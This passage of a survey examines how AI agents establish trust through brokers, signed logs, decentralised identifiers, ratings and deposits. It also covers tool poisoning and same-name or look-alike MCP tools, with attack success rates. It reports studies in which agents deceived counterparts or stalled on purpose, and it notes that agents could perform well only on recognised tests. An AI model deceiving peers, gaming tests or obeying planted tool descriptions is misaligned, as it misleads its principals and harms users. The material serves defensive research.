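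The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has progressed further than King and colleagues'. An IETF working group on identity for software adopted it in September 2026, although adoption only means that the group will develop the text. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an individual draft from Anthropic, applies Kasselman and colleagues' framework to platforms that host many agents for each customer. The platform runs a separate issuer for each customer, and a service that trusts that issuer's published keys can accept all of the customer's agents without registering each one.

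### What the broker can read

With TLS alone, the marketplace can read every quote and order, because each message is in plain text between the incoming and outgoing connections. Agents can prevent this by encrypting the content end to end, so that only the members of a conversation hold the keys. AGNTCY's messaging system, SLIM, offers this as an option through Messaging Layer Security (MLS), a standard for encrypted groups. The relay then forwards messages using only metadata, but this still reveals a good deal because SLIM addresses include the organisation and the service. A relay could therefore see that the publisher's purchasing agent contacted three mills on Monday and only one on Tuesday.

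End-to-end encryption also prevents the marketplace from checking the schema, searching for planted instructions or noticing that two sellers are discussing prices. Muscariello and colleagues list three places where messages can still be inspected: at the sender before encryption, at the receiver after decryption, or at a gateway that joins the conversation as a member. A dishonest sender can skip its own check. A check at the receiver protects an honest receiver but does nothing when both sides collude. A gateway can catch both problems, but it can again read everything.

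Agent Gateway is a program that inspects agents' traffic, whereas SLIM encrypts its sessions. It terminates the TLS connection, reads the request and holds it until a rule or a separate checking service allows, changes or rejects it. This adds delay, and the operator must decide whether a failure of the checking service should block all traffic, which stops trade, or let it through unchecked. The gateway also cannot recall streamed text that it has already passed on, so it has to hold the whole reply to remove, for example, a customer's address before anyone sees it.

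Agent Mesh can combine the two. Its routers carry only encrypted traffic, but an organisation can place Agent Gateway in front of its own node to inspect requests before they enter the network. This works only if agents cannot bypass the gateway. The control plane is also still the trust root. An operator who cannot read the traffic could still issue a credential to an impostor, and other members would then encrypt their messages to that impostor.

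A marketplace might leave the order fields of each message readable and encrypt the notes. King and colleagues mention selective decryption of fields but leave the details to a later version. The marketplace could then check price and quantity, but planted instructions are more likely to be in the encrypted free-text notes. When a gateway decrypts messages, King and colleagues would require that both sides know and consent, and that the gateway log every inspection and re-encrypt the messages afterwards. If the gateway changes a message and signs the new version, it must also keep evidence of the sender's original signature so that the mill can tell the publisher's words from the marketplace's.

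Encryption also complicates suspension. According to Muscariello and colleagues, revoking an agent's credential does not by itself remove the agent from an existing MLS group. If the marketplace suspends a mill, somebody must also remove the mill's agent from its open conversations and change the keys, or the agent may keep reading the messages.

### Equivocation and ordered records

An agent equivocates when it tells different peers different things about the same matter. Suppose the publisher and a local printer want to combine their orders to get a bulk discount. The mill's selling agent tells the publisher that the printer has accepted £900 a tonne, and tells the printer that the publisher has. Neither has accepted, but each now thinks it is the last to agree. Because the agent talks to each buyer privately, neither can see the contradiction.

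A broker can make it harder for a selling agent to tell two buyers different things by keeping a common ordered record of messages. All three agents use one group channel, and the broker numbers each message and delivers the same sequence to everyone. The seller can still contradict the record in private, but if it signs all its messages, the buyers can prove the contradiction by comparing them. The record does not expose a lie that the seller tells everyone, or contradictions in private messages that nobody compares.

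*Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes ordered group messages and signed records for this purpose, among others. Its "social harness" is a layer of software between an agent and other principals' agents. The researchers did not test it against equivocation, but they tested ordered group messages on a simpler task. A professor's agent had to arrange a staff meeting with the agents of up to seven teaching assistants, each of which could see only its own principal's calendar. In one configuration, every agent used GPT-5.4. In the other, one agent, usually the professor's, used Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers ran each honest set-up ten times.

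Even with honest agents, the mixed configuration failed every time there was more than one assistant if the professor's agent kept a separate memory for each conversation, because the agent could not combine the assistants' replies. With a shared memory, the configuration succeeded in 90% of runs with seven assistants. Moving from one-to-one messages to an ordered group then reduced the average number of messages with five assistants from 237 to 10 for the GPT-5.4 agents and from 185 to 46 for the mixed ones.

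With five assistants, success rates rose from 50% to 60% for the GPT-5.4 agents, a difference of one run, and stayed at 80% for the mixed ones, which did worse in larger groups. The broker controlled the order in which messages arrived but not when agents wrote them. So an agent could start a reply, miss a new proposal that arrived meanwhile and then answer a question the group had already settled. Chugh and colleagues suggest letting an agent start writing only once the group has agreed who speaks next. This would slow every exchange, and the rules would have to stop a hostile agent from keeping the others waiting.

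Ordering did not protect against bad faith either. When one assistant's agent kept inventing reasons to postpone, groups of GPT-5.4 agents booked a meeting in at most 10% of runs, and mixed groups in 30% to 50%. In another test, an agent falsely told its counterpart that an existing commitment had been cancelled. The deception worked every time between GPT-5.4 agents and in 20% to 30% of runs in the mixed configuration. An ordered record would have preserved the false statement for a later dispute but would not have stopped the booking.

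In one attack, five students' agents each asked the professor's agent about a different weekday, and an adversary combined the answers. This revealed the whole week's calendar in 60% of runs with GPT-5.4 and 30% with the mixed configuration. The attack depended on keeping the conversations separate, since each request looked harmless by itself. A broker able to read all five might have noticed the pattern, which is a reason to let brokers inspect messages, but end-to-end encryption would prevent that.

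### When the broker is the problem

The discussion so far has assumed that the broker is honest and competent. The best evidence that intermediaries abuse their position comes from a related service, the LLM API router, which sits between an agent and the companies that provide its models. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the router holds the full text of every prompt, reply and tool call, and that the agent cannot tell a genuine reply from a substitute. A coding agent that receives an altered command will run it with the developer's permissions. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues, who found malicious routers in use that could alter tool calls or steal secrets. A marketplace that reads and forwards plain text has the same opportunity, though the finding does not show how common such abuse is.

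A broker can expose agents to attack through carelessness alone. Reid and colleagues cite a disclosure that Moltbook, the social platform for agents, let anyone edit any existing post without logging in. An agent could check a post, find it safe and later return to a version that contained an attack.

A third danger is that the broker favours its own business. Suppose the marketplace starts selling its own brand of paper. It could rank that paper first, read the mills' quotes before making its own, or delay a rival's reply until the buyer gives up. Encryption would hide the quotes but would not prevent biased rankings or delays. Reid and colleagues leave market failures out of their analysis and treat a platform that introduces its own agents like any other participant. This keeps their study focused on interactions between agents but overlooks the conflict of interest, since only the platform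 controls the search results and the official log. The concern is based on the platform's incentives and powers, not on measurements of how agent marketplaces behave.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes securing routers by running them inside attested hardware, a protected part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. This prevents the operator from secretly substituting a program that copies or alters messages, but users must still trust the chip's maker and the program itself. A marketplace could run its relay this way, but if its ranking program were biased, attestation would not correct the bias.

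### Keeping the broker's records honest

A dispute between a mill and the marketplace's own paper business would turn on a log that one of the parties keeps. To make changes visible, the marketplace can link the entries in a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data that changes if the data changes. For entry number *n* with content *e*ₙ, the log stores

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *n*, *e*ₙ)

where H is the hash function and *h*ₙ₋₁ is the fingerprint of the entry before. Anyone who alters entry 40 changes its fingerprint, which then no longer matches the one used in entry 41.

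However, the marketplace could alter entry 40 and then recalculate every later fingerprint. *aiAuthZ* (2026) notes that, in a log of this kind, such a rewrite can be detected only if somebody outside has kept an earlier fingerprint. The marketplace would therefore have to regularly publish its latest fingerprint or send it to members, so that it could not withdraw it later.

The marketplace could also keep two valid logs and show one to the publisher and the other to the mill. A hash chain alone does not reveal this equivocation. Members can detect it by comparing the fingerprints they have received, because two different fingerprints for the same position prove that the marketplace has shown them different logs. They must exchange the fingerprints over a channel the marketplace does not control. *AUDITA* (2026), a design for auditing systems with several principals, traces this defence to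 SUNDR, an older storage system.

None of this reveals whether the marketplace left an entry out. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another logging design, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that no improvement to the log itself can help. Two histories can have identical logs even if every action followed the rules in one, while in the other somebody also broke a rule and left no entry. An auditor who sees only the log must give the same verdict on both, so the log cannot establish that everyone complied. In a test that Zhao cites, researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries into agents' records. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own harness flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

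A missing entry can therefore be detected only by comparing the log with a record that someone else wrote. The marketplace keeps such a record of its members' agents' actions, and the members can keep one of the marketplace's actions. Reid and colleagues propose that each participant sign the segment of the log that covers its own agents' actions and that a shared identity system join the segments. If both the publisher and the mill have signed records of an order that is missing from the marketplace's log, the marketplace must explain the omission. But a signature shows only that a participant stands by its account, not that the event happened, so two members could sign records of an order they invented.

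Disputes over lost messages are harder to settle. If an order appears in the publisher's log but not in the mill's, the marketplace may have dropped it or the mill may be hiding it. Signed receipts narrow this down. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes the Sello protocol, in which the service that receives a call signs a statement of what it observed, encrypts it for the calling agent's owner and publishes it in a log that independent witnesses also sign. If the marketplace and the mill each had to issue receipts, the publisher could see how far its order got. A recipient can still refuse to issue a receipt, and the publisher would then know only who issued the last one.

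An outside auditor can compare all these records if the marketplace makes a claim that somebody can check. By Zhao's definition, the claim must specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "We treat all sellers fairly" does not meet this definition, but "Every search in March used version 3 of our ranking formula" could, if the auditor can obtain the seller data and compare the marketplace's search log with results that buyers saved themselves. One proven exception refutes the claim, but confirming it requires evidence covering every search. If the auditor has neither, the verdict is "undecidable". Zhao illustrates the method with invented records and has not tested it on a working system. The audit also checks only whether the marketplace followed its policy, so a formula that openly favours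 the marketplace's own paper would pass.

Competition can give a marketplace's owner a reason to keep its formula fair, because an unfair one loses business if mills and buyers can move to a rival. Moving is easier when agents use common protocols, but Reid and colleagues warn that identity systems are prone to vendor lock-in and that no institution is yet clearly responsible for making them work together. A mill with ten years of good ratings would also have to start again unless the new marketplace accepted them. A seller suspended for fraud could join a rival under a new name unless the marketplaces share suspensions and can recognise the company behind the agent. Market-wide monitoring would be harder too, because each operator would see only part of the trade.

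## How agents establish trust when nobody is in charge

When the publisher's purchasing agent deals with the unknown seller of recycled paper, no identity service covers both companies, and no broker has checked the seller or will settle a dispute. The agent can rely only on what the seller publishes and what others have said about the seller.

### First contact under ANP

The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) is meant for this situation. *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (Chang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes most of what happens once the purchasing agent has located the seller's description, through the seller's website or an indexing service. The contact has six steps:

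1. The purchasing agent takes the seller's decentralised identifier (DID) and resolves it, meaning that it works out where to find the matching DID document. ANP recommends a type of DID called did:wba, which contains a domain name and leads to a file on that website.
2. It fetches the DID document, which lists the seller's public keys and service addresses.
3. If the seller has signed its agent description, the purchasing agent verifies the signature with the public key.
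4. It reads the description, which covers who the agent belongs to, what it offers and how to call it.
5. It sends a first request with the publisher's own DID and signature. As *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) explains, the receiving agent fetches the sender's DID document, verifies the signature and returns a token that works for a limited time.
6. If the agents do not share a message format, they negotiate one.

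*How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026) notes in its account of ANP that the last step is optional. The purchasing agent describes in plain language what it needs and proposes some formats. The seller's agent accepts, refuses or makes a counter-proposal. Once they agree, each side generates code to handle the format, and they test it together before trading. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this is slow and depends on how well the AI writes code, so they suggest that agents save and share the results. The negotiation also lets a stranger's text influence code that the publisher will run, which is a good reason to run that code in isolation.

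### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the sender controls the private key matching the public key in the DID document. With did:wba, it also shows that whoever controls the website published that key. Trust therefore rests on the domain name system and the certificates that secure websites. Anyone who takes over the seller's domain can replace the key and pass every check. Chang and colleagues compare the arrangement to email, where each provider manages its own accounts but they can all exchange messages. They chose it over a blockchain because they doubted that blockchain identity systems could handle enough users.

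As with a signed Agent Card, the signature does not show that the seller is honest or competent, or that the paper exists. Similarly, a tool's signature identifies its publisher but does not make the tool safe.

It also does not show that two DIDs have different owners. ANP advises users to hold several, with a main DID for long-term contacts and others for uses such as shopping, so that companies cannot easily link their activities. The number of DIDs on a network is therefore a poor measure of the number of people behind them.

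ANP also provides a separate key for risky actions such as payments. Each time the agent needs to sign with this key, a person must first confirm, for instance with a fingerprint. The seller can check that the publisher used the right key, but not that a person approved the payment, because the signature would look the same if the publisher's engineers had left the key where the agent could use it freely.

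These checks belong in ordinary code, as token checks do inside one organisation. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) cites earlier work on DIDs for agents, which found that leaving security procedures to a language model alone is a weakness.

### Credentials without a common issuer

A verifiable credential adds a third party's signed statement, such as a certification body's statement that the seller's paper is recycled. The purchasing agent checks the certifier's signature and confirms that the credential has not expired and names the DID whose key the seller controls. The publisher must then decide whether to trust the certifier instead of the seller.

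The technical standards for credentials are mature, but according to Reid and colleagues, agents have no widely trusted issuer. A commercial platform can issue credentials to the agents it hosts but has little reason to do so for others, and people who run agents on their own machines have no comparable issuer. Reid and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service whose certificates helped make encrypted web connections nearly universal. However, Let's Encrypt only has to check that an applicant controls a domain, which software can do in seconds. Confirming which company is responsible for an agent takes more work, and confirming that the agent is competent requires testing.

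Revocation is also difficult. If the certifier finds that the paper is not recycled, it can withdraw the credential, but it does not know which buyers are about to rely on the credential. Reid and colleagues note that current systems rely on short expiry times, which limit the damage as they do for access tokens. But the seller must then renew the credential often and cannot trade if the certifier's service is down. This is particularly awkward for agents that run for months.

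### Six grounds of trust

*Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares six grounds for trusting an agent, including credentials. The table applies the six grounds to the paper seller.

| Ground | What the publisher relies on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | A signed credential, usually from a third party | The issuer is careless or corrupt, or revokes too late |
| Claim | The seller's own description | The description is false or mistaken |
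| Proof | Cryptographic evidence of what a program did | The program correctly did something harmful, or the seller proved only the favourable steps |
| Stake | A deposit that the seller loses if it cheats | Cheating pays more than the deposit, or the judges collude |
| Reputation | Ratings from earlier customers | The ratings are fake, or the seller builds up a good record and then cheats on a large order |
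| Constraint | Limits on what the agents can do | The limits have gaps, or are so tight that the agent is of little use |

The protocols combine these grounds for trust differently. A2A relies mainly on claims, made in Agent Cards, and on constraints that each company sets for its own network. It uses login certificates and tokens as briefs. It does not specify ratings, deposits or proof that an agent did its work correctly.

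The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), from Google, PayPal and others, uses briefs and proofs. Its central document is the mandate, a signed credential that records what the user authorised, such as a spending limit. A mandate shows that the user authorised a purchase, but not that the agent chose well. AP2 also constrains agents by withholding card details from them.

ERC-8004, a standard for agent registries on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, covers the widest range, combining agents' descriptions of themselves with ratings and optional checks backed by proofs or deposits. NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), uses briefs. Hu and Rong do not assess ANP, but by their definitions its descriptions are claims and its signatures are very limited proofs.

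Hu and Rong conclude that no single basis for trust is enough and that the evidence required should increase with the possible harm. The publisher could read a stranger's price list based on a claim alone. For a small, reversible order, it would want a signed agreement and perhaps a small deposit. For a large order, it would want proofs and a deposit that covers the worst possible loss. Hu and Rong argue for this design but did not test it. The approach also suits digital services better than physical goods, since no cryptographic proof can show that a warehouse contains paper.

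### The lemons problem

Claims take almost no effort to make, which can damage a whole market. In *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, Mittal (2026) applies to such claims the economist George Akerlof's 1970 argument about used cars. Buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons"), so they offer an average price. Owners of good cars find this too low and withdraw, so the average quality falls, which lowers the price buyers will pay.

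The same could happen if the publisher looked for an agent to translate book contracts. One agent gets 92% of clauses right and another 55%, but both list "contract translation" as a skill, and neither A2A nor MCP has a field for reliability, so the publisher would pay both the same. The better provider spends more on models and testing but earns nothing extra, so it has no reason to keep spending more. The weaker provider may not be lying, because language models often misjudge their own abilities.

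Mittal proposes a software layer on top of the existing protocols, with three remedies. Each agent would publish a measured success rate, along with the test used, the test date and the model version. Callers would screen agents themselves, for instance by sending a clause they already have a good translation of, or rely on an independent tester who publishes reproducible results. A shared record would track how each agent performs on real work, and earlier evidence would expire when the provider changed its model.

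These measures work if they make pretending too expensive. Let *g* be what a weak provider gains by passing as a good one, and *c* what it must spend to keep up the pretence. Overclaiming stops paying when

*c* > *g*

If passing as a good translator brings in an extra £40 a month, faking the tests must cost more than £40. Good providers must also be able to afford the tests, or they will leave too.

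Mittal illustrates this with a simulated market in which half the providers initially invest in reliability. Reliable providers succeed 92% of the time and the others 55%. When callers accepted providers' claims without checking them, investment fell to almost nothing within a few rounds, and the success rate fell to 55%. When pretending to be reliable cost 1.5 times what a provider gained from it, 58% of providers invested. Callers could then tell which providers to use, so their success rate was close to 92%.

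The difference grows when agents pass work along a chain. If five agents must all succeed and each does so 55% of the time, the chain succeeds in only 5% of cases (0.55⁵). At 92% each, it succeeds in 66%. Mittal also adds a check after each step that catches half of the remaining errors, which raises the figure to just over 80%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but agents built on similar models may make correlated errors.

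The simulation did not use any language models. Mittal chose the success rates and assumed that callers could recognise a correct answer, so the results illustrate the theory but do not measure the size of the problem in real markets. The remedy does little to discourage pretending if nobody can easily check a translation, or if a provider can drop a bad record by taking a new name. Screening can also miss deliberate deception, because an agent that recognises a test can do its best work on it and less careful work afterwards.

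### Sybil attacks on ratings

Ratings can replace some of this testing, but they can mislead. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) distinguishes reputation, which is an agent's public record, from trust, which is the standard a particular customer sets for a given task. An agent can improve its reputation by accepting only easy work. If the paper seller has 200 good ratings for £20 orders, the publisher knows little about how it would handle an order for £5,000.

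A more basic problem is that the 200 customers may all be the seller. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many independent participants. Reid and colleagues trace the idea to a 2002 paper by John Douceur, who argued that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. Remote participants are visible only through their messages, and one computer can send messages under many names. Requiring each identity to do resource-intensive work only limits the attacker to as many identities as its resources can support.

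Suppose ten real customers give the seller an average of 2.0 out of 5. The seller creates forty identities, and each gives it 5.0. The average becomes

(10 × 2.0 + 40 × 5.0) / 50 = 4.4

If the rating system knew that one principal was behind the forty identities, it could count them as a single rating:

(10 × 2.0 + 1 × 5.0) / 11 ≈ 2.3

Using the median instead of the average would not help here, because most of the ratings are fake. A system that cannot link identities to principals has no simple way to recover the true score.

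Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, give a general formula for the number of top ratings an attacker needs. To raise the average of *n* ratings from *m* to a target *t*, when the highest possible rating is *v*, the attacker needs

*k* = *n*(*t* − *m*) / (*v* − *t*)

rounded up to a whole number. For the seller, this is 10 × 2.4 / 0.6 = 40. The number grows in proportion to the number of honest ratings, so an established competitor is harder to imitate than a new one, but only by as much as the extra identities cost.

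Sybil identities also let a seller with bad ratings abandon its identity and return under a new one, which researchers call whitewashing. One party can use several identities to make collusion look like the independent decisions of many sellers.

### What Moltbook's numbers show

Moltbook, the social platform for AI agents, shows how easily one person can create many identities. The security company Wiz examined the platform's exposed database on 31 January and 1 February 2026. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the platform had 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, roughly 88 agents per owner. Anyone could register millions of agents with a simple program, because the platform did not limit the rate of registration. It also had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person using a script.

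Running many agents becomes a Sybil attack when they pose as independent participants in something that counts them, such as a vote or a rating. The publisher runs several agents openly, and a hobbyist might run dozens as an experiment, but neither is an attack in itself. Moltbook let agents vote on posts and build up a score, so people with several agents could have attacked it this way, but the ratio of agents to people does not show how many did. Wiz saw the ratio mainly as a sign of how young the field was.

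The figure of 17,000 is also uncertain because it counts owner accounts, and one person could have opened several. An average of 88 agents per owner could mean that most owners had a few while a handful had thousands. The data come from the platform's early days, before Meta agreed to buy it in March, as reported in Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026).

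Moltbook's operator could have limited registrations, but nobody can impose a limit on everyone on the open web. Reid and colleagues suggest giving each person at most one root credential and linking every agent to a verified principal, so that a rating system can group agents by owner. These checks usually rely on identity documents, phone numbers or bank cards, which are hard to extend to everyone and bring back the central issuers that decentralised systems try to avoid. They also conflict with ANP's advice to keep several unlinked DIDs. Rating systems could instead look for suspicious patterns, such as many accounts that behave alike, but attackers can learn to vary their accounts' behaviour.

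### ERC-8004 and NANDA in practice

The ERC-8004 standard gives the best evidence so far of how open ratings work for agents. It launched on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026 and on two others, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain, so no single operator can remove an entry. ERC-8004 defines three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing it, the Reputation Registry stores ratings, and the Validation Registry is supposed to store independent checks of agents' work.

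Xiong and colleagues collected all identity and rating records on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. By then, users had registered 173,473 agents and submitted about 155,000 ratings.

| Finding by Xiong and colleagues | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
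| Reviewers flagged as likely Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left without ratings once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registrations were placeholders. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a separate study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that also found many registrations but little activity.

The ratings were easy to manipulate. Owners are not allowed to rate their own agents, but they can do so from a new wallet. At the median costs in the table, the forty fake ratings in the paper example would cost about $2.20 on Ethereum and 11 cents on Base. A single rating could be enough to distort an agent's average, because the registry accepts almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. Even honest ratings are hard to average, because some reviewers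 enter a score out of 5 and others enter revenue in dollars in the same field.

At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain had no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task. Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring such evidence, along with fixed rating scales, medians instead of averages and a cap on each reviewer's influence. Proof of payment would offer limited protection, because a seller can buy from itself through a second wallet and get most of the money back.

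The Sybil figures are estimates. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets traced back to the same original source of funds, which doesn't prove a common owner, since a cryptocurrency exchange or a sponsor can fund the wallets of many unrelated people. But the largest groups also moved from agent to agent giving the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. Among agents that had both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings typically raised scores by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

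The designers of ERC-8004 did not intend the plain average as a measure of trust. In the standard, they warn about Sybil attacks and expect each user to choose which reviewers to count, or to rely on outside services that assess reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that these services had not yet emerged and that none of the three blockchains had a working Validation Registry. The proofs and deposits that Hu and Rong credited to the standard were therefore specified but not available. The sums at risk were still small, with a median of $0.70 in payments per agent on Base.

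Reid and colleagues described NANDA in August 2026 as still under development. Its planned registry would be spread over many institutions and would list signals such as an agent's accuracy, punctuality and number of incidents. Reid and colleagues warn that these signals would come from the agents' reports about one another, so the agents could inflate or poison them, and no operator would be responsible for the resulting score. Language models add a further bias because they tend to give praise more weight than criticism when they summarise opinions. Reid and colleagues found no reputation system in use that both resisted Sybil attacks and encouraged negative reports.

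### How large must a deposit be?

A deposit can deter fraud even if the seller has no history. The seller hands over money in advance and loses it if a judge finds that it cheated. Let *G* be the extra profit from cheating, *D* the deposit and *p* the chance that the judge detects the fraud and takes the deposit. If the seller keeps the profit even when caught, it can expect to gain

*G* − *pD*

from cheating. This is negative, and cheating does not pay, when

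*D* > *G* / *p*

Suppose the seller can make an extra £900 by passing off ordinary paper as recycled, and the chance of detection is 30%. The deposit must be more than £3,000. If better inspection raised the chance to 90%, a deposit just over £1,000 would be enough. If the judge could also recover the profit, the seller would keep it only when undetected, and the condition would become *D* > *G*(1 − *p*) / *p*, which means more than £2,100 at a 30% chance of detection.

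The formula assumes that the deposit covers one deal. A seller who cheats ten buyers at once against the same £3,000 deposit makes £9,000 and still profits if caught, so each order needs its own deposit. Honest sellers can also lose deposits by mistake. If a seller has a 2% chance of wrongly losing £3,000, each order costs it £60 on average, which may be more than its profit on the order. Hu and Rong add that large deposits favour wealthy companies, and that no deposit stops an attacker who is willing to lose it to cause harm.

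### Who decides that a seller cheated?

A program on a blockchain can settle some disputes by checking whether a payment arrived or whether the buyer signed a receipt, but it cannot tell whether the paper delivered is recycled. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) make the general point in their survey of the field, *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*. A blockchain can preserve a record that all parties recognise, but it cannot determine whether an agent reasoned correctly, whether information is true or whether a tool call was safe.

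The buyer cannot be the judge either, because it could accept good paper, allege fraud and demand the deposit. A panel open to any agent would be vulnerable to a Sybil attack, in which the seller supplies most of the judges. If panel members put up their own deposits, somebody would have to judge the panel. Hu and Rong recommend defining fraud in advance by conditions that others can verify. The buyer and seller could agree, for instance, that a named laboratory will test a sample of the paper.

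The laboratory then has some of the power of a broker. Both sides must trust it to be competent and impartial, and somebody must hold the deposit until it reports. But its authority covers only this order, and it cannot bar the seller from dealing with others.

### Limiting losses to strangers

Of the six grounds, only constraint does not depend on evidence about the seller. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to assume that any agent they meet on the open web may be hostile, however cooperative it seems. They describe two ways to operate there. An organisation can restrict its agent to a narrow task with few tools, such as giving standard customer-service answers. Or it can give the agent more freedom but limit what the agent may risk and have it deal mainly with parties that use the same voluntary identity standards.

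The publisher might let its purchasing agent spend at most £200 on a first order and pay only on delivery. But one seller can appear under many DIDs, and a seller with 25 of them could cost the publisher £5,000 in first orders. The publisher therefore also needs to limit its total spending with unverified sellers, even if this means turning away some honest ones.

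## How agents acquire capabilities that nobody authorised

A spending limit caps how much the publisher can lose to a stranger, but it does not control which capabilities the purchasing agent acquires. An agent can gain new capabilities by connecting to a new tool, loading a new skill or handing work to an unfamiliar agent. This is often intended, so the attacks are easiest to understand as departures from the normal process.

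### How an agent normally gains a tool

Suppose an engineer at the publisher wants the purchasing agent to calculate freight costs and finds an MCP server with a tool for this. The tool reaches the agent in five steps, each of which could include a check.

| Step | What happens | Check that could sit here |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The engineer, a shared settings file or the agent itself adds the server, and the harness requests its list of tools | Who runs this server, and did the publisher approve it? |
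| Description | The harness copies each tool's name, description and input format into the text that the model reads | Is this the text the publisher approved, and does it describe only this tool? |
| Selection | The model or the harness picks a tool for the task | Does the name lead to the intended provider? |
| Call | The harness sends the request, with details such as weight and destination | Does the call fit the user's request and the agent's permissions? |
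| Result | The harness adds the server's answer to the text that the model reads | Does the answer contain instructions as well as data? |

Most of these checks are up to whoever builds or runs the harness. MCP sets no limits on the length or content of a tool's description. For *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) read the code of eleven agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build harnesses. All eleven passed descriptions to the model unchecked. The notes on each input field and the tool's results reach the model the same way.

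### Two tools with the same name

Each server names its own tools, so two servers can offer tools with the same name. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) tested this case using a hypothetical financial institution whose AI assistant authorises payments through a provider the bank has approved. The test program connected to two MCP servers, one legitimate and one simulating an attacker's, that both offered a payment tool with the same name. The attacker could place a server where the program would find it, but could not break into computers or intercept traffic.

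The researchers kept the payment task the same and varied how the program found the servers, which rule it used to choose between the tools, and how the tools were ordered or described. They ran 100 trials per condition and counted how often the program called the attacker's tool even though the legitimate one was available.

| Selection rule | Condition | Calls to the wrong provider |
|---|---|---|
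| First match in a fixed list of servers | Legitimate server first | 0 of 100 |
| First match in a fixed list of servers | Attacker's server first | 100 of 100 |
| First match in a registry directory | File names put the legitimate server first | 0 of 100 |
| First match in a registry directory | File names put the attacker's server first | 100 of 100 |
| Best match between task and description | Legitimate tool's description sounds more trustworthy | 0 of 100 |
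| Best match between task and description | Attacker's description sounds more trustworthy | 100 of 100 |
| Best match, with ties broken at random | Identical descriptions | 52 of 100 |

In the first six conditions a fixed rule determined the outcome, so running a hundred trials adds little to running one. The 52 wrong calls in the last condition are about what random choice would produce. Still, the experiment shows that a name does not bind a tool to its provider. The program followed its selection rule correctly every time, and when it reached the wrong company, the protocol gave no indication of the error.

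This set-up does not show how often this happens in practice. The attacker's server was already connected, and the program chose by fixed rules, with no language model named in the set-up. Real frameworks also handle duplicate names differently. Pydantic AI, for example, refuses to register a second tool with a name already in use. In the tests by Shaikh and Montaruli, this blocked 14 of 45 attack scenarios before anything reached the model, although its developers had not intended it as a defence against poisoned descriptions. For five other frameworks, the connecting software would have failed or dropped one of the tools, so the researchers merged the two servers' lists themselves and kept the malicious version.

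An attacker can also use a name that resembles a trusted one. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 types of attack on nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, all with the same harness. Look-alike servers succeeded in 94.8% of trials and look-alike tools in 58.5%. For eight of the nine models, look-alike tools succeeded in exactly 60% of trials, which suggests that the outcome depended more on the scenario than on the model. But when a malicious server registered tools meant to replace legitimate ones, it succeeded in only 0.7% of trials, though a different harness might give a different result.

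### Descriptions that mislead the model

A tool can be selected because its description oversells it. Some systems use a router, a program that picks a few tools from a large catalogue before the agent chooses among them. In a small pilot, *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) added one malicious tool to such a catalogue. When the tool's description included an instruction to always select it, a router built on a language model offered it to the agent in 39 of 39 tasks. With two milder descriptions, the router never offered the tool. One tool is too few to estimate a general rate, but the pilot shows that attackers can target the router itself.

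Tool poisoning goes further, because the description also contains instructions about other tools. The freight tool's description might claim that every payment needs an extra step, and the agent might then carry out that step with the payment tool it already has. The agent doesn't have to call the freight tool for this to happen, because the model reads the description as soon as the server is connected. An auditor who looked only at the call log would see approved tools in use.

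The first large test of this attack was *MCPTox*, by Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025). They took 353 real tools from 45 MCP servers and used language models to help write 1,348 malicious test cases, which they checked by hand. In each case, the model being tested read the descriptions of a server's real tools along with one poisoned description, then received an ordinary user request. An attack succeeded if the model tried to carry out the malicious action with one of the real tools.

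Across 20 model settings, the average attack success rate was 36.5%, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b with its reasoning mode off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that altered a detail of a tool call the user had asked for, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded most often, at 46.7%. They are also the hardest to spot, because the agent uses the expected tool at the expected time. Models almost never refused outright, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in under 3% of cases. Most unsuccessful attacks failed because the model ignored the planted text.

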